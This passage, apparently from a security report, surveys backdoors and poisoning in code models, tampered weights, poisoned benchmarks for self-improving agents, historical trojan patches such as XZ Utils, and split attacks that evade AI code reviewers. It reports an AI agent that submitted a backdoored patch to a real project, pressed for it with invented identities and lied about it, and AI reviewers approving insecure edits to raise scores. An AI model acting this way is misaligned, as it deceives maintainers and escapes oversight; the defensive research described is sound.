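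In a collection of 10,000 code files, 200 of them poisoned, with *D* = 30 and *w* = 1, the variance along the line is about 18.6. If the largest harmless difference in the collection, perhaps between short scripts and long programs, has a variance of 10, the method picks out the poison. A typical poisoned file then scores around 860 and a typical clean one around 1. But with only 10 poisoned files, the variance along the same line falls to 1.9. The method then picks out the difference between scripts and programs, so the defender deletes unusual but harmless files and leaves the poisoned ones in.

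In this example, the method fails once the poisoned share drops below about 1%. At 0.00016%, the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, *D* would have to exceed roughly 2,400 instead of 30. If a fixed number of documents is enough for an attack, the poison becomes harder to find this way as the training set grows.

Spectral signatures are harder to apply to code than to images. For an image classifier, the defender can examine one label at a time, comparing pictures of cats only with other pictures of cats. Code generation has no labels to group examples by, and code varies naturally by language, purpose and author. An attacker can also vary the trigger and the harmful code so that the poisoned examples have less in common. Checking several directions of high variance instead of one may catch some of these examples, but it also flags more harmless files. Hu and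 colleagues expect anomaly filters to find little in their poisoned documents, which read like ordinary technical writing. They base this on the design of their attack and did not test spectral signatures.

Some recent work on code models instead starts from a known harmful completion and looks for the training data that caused it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, a system from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas. CodeTracer summarises the completion's unsafe behaviour, searches the fine-tuning data for the 500 files with the most similar logic, and has a language model judge each one. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples and cost about a third of a dollar per completion. Removing the files it identified brought the attacks'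 success rate close to zero.

CodeTracer can work even when only a small share of the training data is poisoned, but someone has to notice a harmful completion first. By then, the organization may already have deployed it. The three unsafe patterns in the main tests, including disabled certificate checks, are also common in harmless code. A low false-alarm rate would mean little unless the clean files included many such harmless uses.

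### Tampered model files

An organisation that downloads a model usually receives the weights without the training data, so it cannot use either method. It also has to trust everyone who could have changed the model file. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study published in November (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

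In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security vendor AISLE, Mada tampered with five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each was supposed to repair security bugs normally, except in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. There it was supposed to make the correct repair and add one harmless line that printed a message. The trigger was the project itself, which the model recognised from file paths and coding style, so a search for a suspicious word would find nothing.

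Mada tested each of the five models on 941 repair tasks. They all added the line in all 613 kernel tasks, including 463 based on four files absent from their training data. None added it in the other 328 tasks, some of which came from other operating systems' kernels. Every repair was correct. Because only 328 tasks covered other code, a model could add the line in up to about 1% of such code without the test revealing it, but a buyer would be unlikely to notice that in a trial either.

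AISLE sells a security product that can run on such models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The extra line was also conspicuous and always the same. The test shows that a model can limit its misbehaviour to one project, but not that it can hide a serious flaw from a careful reviewer. Mada writes that statistical defences built for image classifiers do not work on code backdoors triggered by meaning, but reports no test of them. He recommends testing a downloaded model in the settings an attacker would most want to target. The imaginary shop would test it on its own checkout code, since a tampered model might still do well on public test problems.

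Defenders can check a model file for tampering without guessing the backdoor's trigger. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a different Microsoft project, in which researchers implanted a backdoor by changing fewer than 10 seldom-used neurons, without retraining the model. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly derives from, both before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout the weights, whereas the implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places.

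If the shop uses a published model without changing it, the file should match the developer's copy exactly. A fine-tuned model is harder to judge, because an attacker who adds a backdoor by further training may alter the weights as broadly as an honest developer would. The comparison then shows that someone changed the model, but not what the change does. It also would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original model.

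Microsoft's researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered neurons when asked to look. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the vendor Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that catching experimental changes does not show that the agents would catch changes an attacker had designed to evade them.

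Another Microsoft tool needs neither the original weights nor the training data. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, isolates suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. A fragment ranks higher if it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes the output much less random, or still works when only part of it is present. The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor like AISLE's, whose trigger is a project's identity instead of a phrase, may therefore be harder to detect, especially if the harmful code changes from file to file.

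### Benchmarks that teach an agent to write insecure code

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) asks whether an attacker who controls only a benchmark could make later versions of a self-improving agent write insecure code on unrelated tasks. The agent attempts the benchmark tasks, examines its failures, edits its own instructions or tools, and repeats the process over several generations, while the underlying model stays the same. The title refers to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on a compiler that reinserts its own backdoor.

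Their main attack targeted certificate validation. When a program opens a secure web connection (HTTPS), it checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Code that skips this check lets someone on the network impersonate the server. If the shop's delivery-cost service skipped it, an attacker could send false prices while posing as a courier.

The poisoned benchmark contained five Python exercises in fetching data over HTTPS. The test servers presented certificates that no recognised authority had issued, so a program could pass only by disabling certificate validation. The clean benchmark was identical except that its servers had trusted certificates.

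Roesner and Kohno tried this on three published agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) writes new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits the instructions of its coding component after three AI reviewers have considered each proposal. In Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, one component rewrites the instructions of the component that carries out tasks. After 4 to 12 generations, depending on the system, the researchers gave the resulting agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each. The servers in these tasks had valid certificates, and nothing in the task descriptions suggested disabling certificate validation.

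| Agent | Model | Solutions without validation after the poisoned benchmark, by run | After the clean benchmark, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| DGM, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| DGM, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 | Not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
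| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 (one run) | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |

The DGM results overstate what an outside attacker could do, because the researchers had to change the agent's prompt, which they did not need to do for SICA or Hyperagents. The original prompt called for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the DGM never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Even with the altered prompt, gpt-oss-120b created an insecure tool in one run but never used it.

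The contaminated agents also wrote insecure code in larger tasks. Roesner and Kohno wrote five such tasks, in which HTTPS was incidental, such as installing a software package or fetching a user's picture, and ran each three times. The contaminated agents disabled validation in 10 to 15 of the 15 solutions, depending on the agent and the wording, while the original agents never did.

### When the attack succeeds

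Roesner and Kohno identify several conditions that were sufficient for success, but they don't claim that all of them are necessary. The benchmark rewards insecure code, and the model normally writes the secure version. A model that already wrote the insecure version would pass from the start, so the benchmark would not push it to change. The model is also already able to write the insecure code. Disabling certificate validation is common in Python, for example, whereas attempts to teach a custom backdoor mostly failed. Finally, the tasks give few clues about when the insecure code is appropriate, so the agent adopts a general rule instead of an exception.

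Finally, the insecure code has to work normally when it isn't under attack. A program that skips validation fetches data from an honest server just as well as one that checks, so it passes ordinary tests and nothing pushes later generations to add the check.

These conditions helped the researchers find other attacks. Agents learned from a second benchmark to skip signature checks on the digital tokens that many websites use to identify users. They skipped the checks in 43 of 48 solutions for the altered DGM, 35 for Hyperagents and 15 for SICA. However, each combination was run only once or twice, and every task in each poisoned benchmark encouraged the same flaw. Roesner and Kohno do not know whether a few poisoned tasks in a large, respectable benchmark would have the same effect. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, but its results varied so much between agents that a newer model alone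 may not solve the problem.

### Detecting and removing the contamination

In these experiments, the agents' new instructions or tools openly disabled validation, so static analysis or an engineer reading the edits could have caught the contamination. Roesner and Kohno recommend auditing both the benchmark and the resulting agent, but expect attackers to respond with less obvious flaws.

AI reviewers were less reliable because they were also aiming to raise the benchmark score. In SICA's runs with Qwen, all three reviewers supported applying the insecure rule everywhere, and their only objections were about complexity and testing. With Sonnet, the component that proposed edits called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the rule stayed unchanged.

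The researchers then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the agent's later solutions were insecure. In the next generation it objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single trial, so it cannot establish a detection rate. Roesner and Kohno suggest letting a security check block a change regardless of the score, and adding a private benchmark that rewards secure code. They also see a role for human supervision.

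After more generations on the clean benchmark, the contaminated agents still disabled validation in 28 to 30 of 30 solutions. A benchmark built to penalise this flaw reduced the count to 8 of 30 for the altered DGM and to zero for the other two agents, although only Hyperagents deleted the insecure instruction entirely. A defender can build such a benchmark only if they already know which flaw the poisoning introduced.

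General security tests can miss the problem for the same reason. The researchers added a certificate validation task to CWEval, a public benchmark that tests whether code is both secure and functional. The contaminated agents passed that task about half the time because its description never mentioned HTTPS and so often didn't trigger the insecure rule. After several generations on this benchmark, the agents still disabled validation in at least 27 of 30 ordinary solutions.

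## Patches that hide a backdoor

A trojan patch hides a harmful function behind useful work, unlike the openly insecure edits in Roesner and Kohno's experiments. That function is often a backdoor, a secret way around the checks on who can use a program and what they can do with it. Most documented cases involve human attackers and open-source software, whose public records let investigators trace how the code got in and who noticed it.

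### The four parts of a trojan patch

In the trojan version of the imaginary shop's Saturday patch, the legitimate purpose is to fix the checkout timeouts. An engineer can confirm that the timeouts were real and have stopped, and already expects edits to the checkout code.

Suppose a patch makes an online checkout accept a particular discount code as proof of payment, so that an order ships without being paid for. The discount code is the trigger, the input or condition that activates the hidden behavior. The patch can be very short because the checkout already has a function that marks orders as paid, and the patch only has to call it in one extra case. A trigger can also be the name of a machine or the way someone builds the program.

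The fourth part is whatever keeps the tests from triggering the hidden effect. Only the attacker knows the discount code, so no test uses it. In other cases, the copy of the program that developers test doesn't contain the harmful code, or the author of the patch also wrote its tests.

### Why the tests pass

Suppose *g* is the checkout program after an honest repair and *h* is the trojan version. The two programs give the same output, *h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*), for every input *x* outside a set of triggers *T*. A test suite runs the program on a finite set of inputs, *S*, and compares each result with the expected one. If *S* contains no triggers, *h* passes exactly the same tests as *g*.

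Programmers usually treat a passing test suite as evidence that the code also works on inputs they did not try. This is often reasonable for accidental bugs, because a checkout that fails on a basket of 41 items will probably also fail on 40 and 42. But an attacker can choose a trigger so specific that the code handles similar inputs normally. If the trigger is a discount code of eight lower-case letters, there are 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possible codes, and a million random guesses would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. Random guessing has practically no chance of finding a trigger that depends on a cryptographic key.

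Coverage tools, which record the lines of code that a test suite runs, help a little. Their list of lines that never ran would include the one that gives away the order. But most projects have many such lines, typically for handling rare errors, and a reviewer has little reason to pick out this one.

Tests that don't check security can miss harmful code even when the code lacks a well-chosen trigger. In the SWEADV benchmark, such tests missed most of the working harmful patches.

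### The Linux kernel, vsFTPd and PHP

| Case | Apparent purpose | Trigger | Hidden effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | Rejecting an invalid combination of options | That combination of options | The program that made the request gains administrator rights |
| vsFTPd, 2011 | A normal release of a file-transfer server | A text smiley in the user name | The server opens a command line to the attacker |
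| PHP, 2021 | Correcting a typing error | A particular word in a web request | The server runs code contained in the request |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A normal release of a compression library | A login attempt signed with the attacker's private key | The attacker can run commands with administrator rights |

In 2003, the developers of the Linux kernel kept their main code in a system called BitKeeper and published a copy in an older system for people who preferred it. An intruder broke into the server that held the copy and added two lines that made the user the administrator while appearing to check whether the user already was. The programming language C uses two equals signs to compare values and one to assign them, and the intruder had written one.

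Larry McVoy, whose company ran BitKeeper, noticed the change, apparently within about a day. It had no matching record in the main repository, which made it suspicious before anyone had worked out what the code did. The change never entered the main version of the kernel.

In the vsFTPd case, the attacker replaced a release file on the project's download site, so there was no commit or pull request for a reviewer to read. The false file was available for about three days, until 3 July 2011, when vsFTPd's author, Chris Evans, learned that it did not match his cryptographic signature. Anyone who downloaded the file could have checked the signature from the start, but it protected only the people who did.

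In March 2021, the attacker in the PHP case added two commits directly to the programming language's main repository under the names of two of its leading developers. PHP used the version-control system Git, which lets anyone enter any name as a commit's author, so the names were not evidence of who wrote the commits. The message on the first commit described it as a typo fix. Other contributors, who routinely read new commits, noticed the backdoor within hours. A developer removed the code, the attacker put it back, and the developers removed it again before any release included it. The project then moved its repository to GitHub. Researchers now use the vsFTPd and PHP backdoors as test cases for automated detectors.

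All three attackers bypassed normal review, which is partly why their changes were discovered so quickly. McVoy and Evans could compare the tampered copy with a record that the attacker did not control. The PHP commits differed so much from their description that reading them was enough to reveal the tampering. An attacker who first gains the project's trust leaves fewer such discrepancies.

### XZ Utils

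XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. For years, one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In 2022, several other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. Investigators suspect that the same people controlled these accounts, which had almost no public presence outside the campaign. Jia Tan gradually gained the rights of a maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023.

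The backdoor arrived in February 2024, more than two years after the first patches. Its main part was in compressed files in the project's repository, presented as test data. People expect such files to be unreadable, and these did nothing by themselves. The script that activated them was only in the release files that Jia Tan published separately, so a package built from the repository alone would not have contained a working backdoor. The script also checked the build and acted only if it was producing an installable package for common types of Linux system, so a developer who compiled and tested the library in another way got a clean copy.

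The XZ backdoor targeted SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH does not normally use the XZ library, but several Linux distributors had modified SSH in a way that loaded it. Once loaded, the library replaced one of SSH's functions with the attacker's version. Only someone with a particular private key could use the backdoor, so a person who discovered it without having the key could not have exploited it or written a test that triggered it.

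Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring the performance of a development version of Debian Linux. SSH logins were using too much processor time, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund also remembered odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to the XZ library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release.

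The backdoored program produced the same output as a clean one for every input that Freund or anyone else could supply, but it took longer because the extra code ran at every login. An ordinary test suite compares outputs, so it would have missed the delay. Freund was measuring time for an unrelated reason, and knew the system well enough not to blame a busy machine. Developers at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, had already found the memory errors and worked with Jia Tan to remove them, without suspecting the cause.

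The affected versions had reached development editions of several Linux distributions but few systems in everyday use. Distributors went back to older versions within hours. Canonical, which produces Ubuntu, rebuilt every package for its next release and delayed the test version by a week because it could not rule out that the backdoor had affected other packages. Collin published a cleaned version two months later. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found that at least 35 ready-made software images on Docker Hub, a public download site, still contained the backdoor. Debian's developers chose to leave their images up as historical records.

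Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. It is also unclear how typical the case is, because undiscovered backdoors are missing from the record. The quick discoveries in the other three cases may reflect which attacks come to light more than how well projects detect them.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test Linux kernel reviewers directly. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, introduced the term "hypocrite commits" for small patches that fix a minor problem while creating a serious one. The existing code may already meet all but one of the conditions for a vulnerability, so the patch only has to add the last. A reviewer sees a short, sensible edit and can recognise the danger only by knowing how distant parts of the kernel behave.

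In August 2020, the researchers emailed several such patches to kernel maintainers under false names. They planned to point out the flaw in any patch a maintainer approved, and to supply a correct version before anyone merged the flawed one. In the paper, they presented the trial as proof that the method was practical.

Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent and had wasted the time of people, many of them volunteers. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying the review process, not the people in it, and the university's ethics board had accepted that the work was not research on human subjects. That position is hard to defend, because the study tested whether particular people would notice a deception. A project can agree to such a test in advance without its reviewers knowing when the patches will arrive. Companies often do this when they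 test their staff with fake phishing emails.

In April 2021, the dispute grew when another member of the research group submitted poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment and barred contributions from the university. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper later that month, shortly before they were due to present it at a leading security conference. They acknowledged they should have worked with the kernel's developers from the start, and said they did not want the paper to serve as a model for other research.

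The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the trial. An ignored patch does no harm, but ignoring it is little evidence that a reviewer can recognise a malicious one. The trial gives no usable detection rate for human review because it included only a handful of patches and there is no agreed way to count the outcomes.

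During the cleanup, volunteers re-examined 435 earlier commits from people at the university, all of which reviewers had accepted. They judged 349 to be correct, but 39 were wrong and still needed repair, and another 25 had contained errors that were later fixed. About 15% had therefore contained a mistake, although the board reported no further deliberate flaws. Honest contributors also make subtle errors, so an error alone does not show that a patch is malicious.

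### An AI agent as the contributor

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project although no human attacker had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running the agent through simulated hacking exercises. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent also used invented identities to press for approval of the code, but the project's maintainer refused it.

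The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a patch with the same structure as the older cases, with a working bug fix as its legitimate purpose. The agent spent 34 hours on the attempt, whereas the XZ campaign took more than two years. The agent used new accounts with no history of honest work, so the maintainer had no particular reason to trust them.

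The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI does not think this error fully explains the behaviour, because agents with the correct instructions also sometimes broke the rules.

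AISI examined 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

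AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. According to the institute, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

### Backdoor or honest mistake?

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, gave the first public warning about the agent's patch. The agent replied that the harmful code was an accidental leftover from private testing, and a second account under its control vouched for the patch, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked another AI model to help assess it, and confirmed that it was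 malicious. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that he had taken the account for a human because it was "clearly lying".

Rahman and colleagues report that practitioners at the supply-chain summit found that a single commit rarely shows intent. The practitioners also discussed signs that might prompt a closer look at a contributor, including commits at unusual hours, changes to files the person does not normally touch, and a sudden switch to new cryptographic keys. They treated these signs as hints, and also saw a risk in relying on any one maintainer or reviewer.

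A contributor's record would have been misleading in the XZ case, because Jia Tan had spent two years building a good one. A record is even less helpful for judging a repair agent, because an agent works at all hours and edits files all over a project. A corrupted model can also produce hundreds of sound patches, as AISLE's tampered models did, with almost no effort from the attacker.

One reply is that a detector does not have to judge intent. If a change lets strangers log in, the project should reject it whether the author was malicious or careless. The maintainer refused the agent's patch because of what the code did, and he did not need to know whether its author was lying or even human. The summit's participants similarly proposed comparing what a package can do before and after a change, for instance whether the new version can open files, start processes or use the network in ways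 the old one could not.

This would probably have worked against the vsFTPd backdoor, because a file-transfer server has no normal reason to offer strangers a command line. It might have worked against XZ, since a compression library should not interfere with logins, but only if someone had examined the finished package as well as the repository. It would have been much less useful against the 2003 change to Linux, because a kernel has to be able to change a user's rights and the two added lines used that ability in one more situation. The shop's trojan patch also adds no new ability, because the checkout already marks orders as paid.

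In those cases the harm depends on who gets access and under what conditions. Detecting it requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow, which is often not clear from the code alone. A function that lets a support worker cancel a payment may be a useful feature in one shop and a backdoor in another. The reply is right that motive is irrelevant to whether a project should accept a change, but finding the harmful capability can be almost as hard as finding the motive.

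Code sometimes contains evidence of intent. Nobody writes a check for one secret key or one odd word by accident, and a commit described as a typo fix should not add a way to run code. The 2003 change contained no such evidence, because a missing equals sign is one of the most common mistakes in C. The best evidence of malice was that the change had arrived through a break-in.

Intent also matters once someone has found the harmful code, because it determines how much else the defender has to check. Repairing one commit may be enough after an honest mistake, but a deliberate attack makes everything else from the same source suspect. This is why Canonical rebuilt all its packages and kernel developers went back over 435 commits. A defender who treats a backdoor as a mistake may remove it and leave another in place.

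For a patch by a repair agent, the equivalent task is to find out what made the agent write it. A misleading bug report, a corrupted model and an ordinary error can all lead to the same code, but each calls for a different response. Unlike with human contributors, investigators can run the agent again. Anthropic did this with the record of the July incident. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, starting from a particular point, Mythos 5 launched the attack on the project in 83% of reruns, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

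The difference suggests that the model, and not only the situation AISI had placed it in, contributed a good deal to the behaviour. But the reruns did not establish what the agent intended. In its follow-up investigation, AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and carried on, while its reasoning frequently treated real targets as part of the simulation. The shop could test a suspicious patch the same way, by giving the original bug report to several unrelated models. If they all write the harmful code, the report is the more likely cause. If only the shop's own model does, the shop should stop using that model and re-examine the patches it wrote earlier.

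## Vulnerabilities spread over several code changes

In a split attack, an attacker divides a vulnerability among several patches that do harm only when all of them are present. Suppose the imaginary shop's storefront and payment service both reject any refund larger than the original payment. One patch removes the storefront's check because the payment service repeats it. A month later, another patch removes the payment service's check. Ordinary refunds still work, but a customer can now claim back more than they paid.

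*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that, in the XZ Utils campaign, an account under the name Hans Jansen submitted patches in June 2023 that added a feature the backdoor used eight months later. An agent's effective permissions can similarly grow over several changes.

### What counts as a split attack

Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, define these attacks precisely enough to test for them by running the software. Their definition uses an exploit, a program that tries to cause the intended harm. A series of changes is a split attack if at least two of them are malicious and it meets three conditions:

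1. The software works after every change.
2. The exploit fails until the last malicious change arrives, and it works once the whole series is in place.
3. Removing any one malicious part disables the exploit without breaking the software.

The last condition must include "without breaking the software" because any exploit will fail against a program that can't start, whether or not the missing part contributed to the attack.

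In notation, S<sub>0</sub> is the original program and S<sub>i</sub> is the program after the first *i* of *k* changes. Of these changes, *m* are malicious (*m* ≥ 2), and the last malicious one is change number *t*. F(S) is 1 if program S works and 0 if it does not, and E(S) is 1 if the exploit succeeds against it and 0 if it fails. S<sub>k</sub><sup>−j</sup> is the final program with malicious part *j* left out. The conditions are then:

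1. F(S<sub>i</sub>) = 1 for every *i* from 0 to *k*.
2. E(S<sub>i</sub>) = 0 for every *i* < *t*, and E(S<sub>k</sub>) = 1.
3. F(S<sub>k</sub><sup>−j</sup>) = 1 and E(S<sub>k</sub><sup>−j</sup>) = 0 for every *j* from 1 to *m*.

The two refund patches meet all of these conditions, since either check is enough to stop an excessive refund. The patches would also meet the conditions if two honest developers had each removed a check that looked like a duplicate, because none of the conditions concerns intent. An attack that includes a redundant change would fail the third condition but be just as harmful. That condition suits a benchmark, where researchers need to know that every change they label malicious is part of the attack.

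It also gives the defender an advantage. If every part is necessary, rejecting any one of them stops the attack.

### How PRWeaver tests code reviewers

To build the benchmark, Wang and colleagues had AI agents look for a security risk in a real repository, write a complete malicious patch with a working exploit, and divide the patch into parts. They kept an attack only if running the software confirmed that it met the conditions above. Two people independently checked whether each case was plausible, and agreed 94.1% of the time before discussing their differences.

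The result is 208 attacks in ten repositories. Just over half are in Pretix, a system for selling event tickets, and Django, a framework for building websites. About 95% of the attacks have two or three parts. In one attack on Pretix's gift cards, three changes each relaxed a different check, and the exploit needed all three.

The researchers tested three AI review tools with two models each. OpenCodeReview, an open-source tool from Alibaba, ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Code ran on Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub's Copilot Code Review ran on GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5. All four models are behind the current frontier, so the detection rates are more useful for comparing review arrangements than for estimating what the best reviewers can now catch.

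A tool counted as detecting an attack only if at least one of its findings correctly identified the planted harm and linked it to a malicious change. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the reports without being told which tool or model had written them. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) uses a similar standard, under which a finding must match the known flaw's trigger, its unsafe operation and the protection it violates.

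Counting every blocked change as a success would make the tools look better. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on 31 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the vulnerability in only 16. In the other eight, a developer could have fixed everything CodeRabbit flagged and still merged the vulnerability. A block for the wrong reason still delays the change and might lead a person to look more closely, so PRWeaver's stricter rates may understate how often a tool would have delayed an attack.

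### One change at a time or the whole series at once

The table gives the share of attacks that each combination detected when it reviewed one pull request at a time.

| Review tool | Model | Whole attack in one change | Attack split over several changes | Split, with 16 harmless changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% | 47% | 34% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 55% |
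| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 71% | 65% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 79% | 66% |
| Copilot Code Review | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 65% | 59% |
| Copilot Code Review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 62% | 56% |

Splitting an attack did not make it harder to detect. The detection rate stayed the same for one combination and rose by one to five percentage points for the others. With 208 attacks and one run of each, differences this small could be due to chance. There is also reason to expect little change, because splitting gives the reviewer several chances to detect the attack and one correct warning is enough.

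The individual parts may still be much harder to recognise than the whole attack. Copilot with Haiku 4.5 caught 62% of split attacks, but if an attack had three parts and the three reviews were independent, a 28% chance of catching each part would produce that figure. The true chance per part is probably higher, because a model that overlooks one part is likely to overlook the others too.

Even with the whole attack in a single pull request, the tools missed 21% to 58% of cases. Placing harmless changes between the parts lowered detection by 5 to 13 percentage points more than splitting alone. In a separate test, in which the researchers also disguised the parts, detection fell by 10 to 18 points. Sonnet 4.6 had the best results throughout, but its detection rate fell as much as any other model's when harmless changes came between the parts.

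Wang and colleagues then compared this kind of review with one that showed the tool the whole series at once. They used Haiku 4.5 in all three tools and increased the number of harmless changes to 24.

| Review tool | One at a time, no harmless changes | One at a time, 24 harmless changes | All at once, no harmless changes | All at once, 24 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 50% | 56% | 16% |
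| Claude Code | 71% | 60% | 67% | 22% |
| Copilot Code Review | 62% | 54% | 61% | 22% |

Reviewing one change at a time still caught 50–60% of the attacks, while reviewing the whole series caught 16–22%. The repository contained the same harmless changes in both cases, but they reduced detection much more when the tool had to review them together with the malicious ones.

Part of this gap may exist because the tools did different amounts of work. Checking a three-part attack among 24 harmless changes takes 27 reviews if each change is reviewed separately, but only one if the whole series is reviewed together. The comparison does not show whether a tool that reviewed the full series would still do so badly if it spent 27 times as long.

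Reviewing each change separately also creates more chances for false alarms. PRWeaver gives no false-alarm rate, but Chen and colleagues measured one for PRGuard, an AI reviewer they built. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, PRGuard blocked 4 of 50 harmless pull requests. At that rate, it would block about two of the 24 harmless changes in such a series. The harmless pull requests they tested were security fixes, so a reviewer might raise fewer alarms on everyday edits.

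In another test, the researchers disabled the commands that let a tool read the repository's history. With 16 harmless changes between the parts, detection fell from 55% to 44% for OpenCodeReview, from 65% to 61% for Claude Code and from 56% to 52% for Copilot. The tools could still read the current code, including malicious parts that had already merged. The history therefore seems to help a little when a tool can look things up as needed.

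All this evidence comes from synthetic attacks, and 195 of the 208 are in Python. Only eight attacks used earlier feedback from a reviewer, whereas a real attacker could test an attack against a public review tool before submitting it. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the models tested. Two researchers labelled a sample of its decisions by hand, but the paper does not report how often their labels matched the judge's.

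Each case was also run only once. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on the same 44 pull requests, its decision on whether to block changed in up to a quarter of cases, although whether it named the vulnerability changed in only about 7%. Such variation could explain a difference of four points, but it could not plausibly explain the fall of 39 to 45 points when the tools reviewed the whole series at once.

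### The browser-cookie case

Some reviewers read the malicious code correctly and still missed the attack. One case involved a "trust this browser" feature, which saves people from entering a second factor, such as a code from their phone, at every login. The login library allauth has a version of this feature that, according to its documentation, gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back at the next login.

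Anyone who steals the cookie can pass for the trusted browser, so the cookie must eventually stop working. In this case, it had a time limit, and a password reset also invalidated it. The server recognised the browser by a fingerprint that included the password hash, a scrambled form of the password. A reset changed the hash, so the old cookie no longer matched.

The attack removed the password hash from the fingerprint and lengthened the time tolerance. If it had only removed the hash, a stolen cookie would still work after a password reset but would expire on time. If it had only lengthened the tolerance, the cookie would work past its intended expiry, but a password reset would invalidate it. With both changes, the cookie kept working after a reset and past its intended expiry, so a user who reset their password after a theft would wrongly believe the old cookie was useless.

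The AI reviewer described both changes correctly, but it treated them as deliberate compromises between security and convenience and reported no security problem. Looking up more code would not have corrected this mistake, because the reviewer had already found the relevant lines. It did not work out what the two changes allowed together, or recognise that the result was unacceptable.

Reviewers can see what the code now does by reading a change, but to judge the change they also need to know what the code must continue to guarantee. The documentation of django-two-factor-auth, a library with a comparable feature, states that a browser stays trusted only while the cookie has not expired, the user has not reset the password, and the device that first authorised the browser is still valid. A reviewer who knew these rules could see that one change breaks the password rule and the other breaks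 the expiry rule, and would have grounds to object even after seeing only one of the changes.

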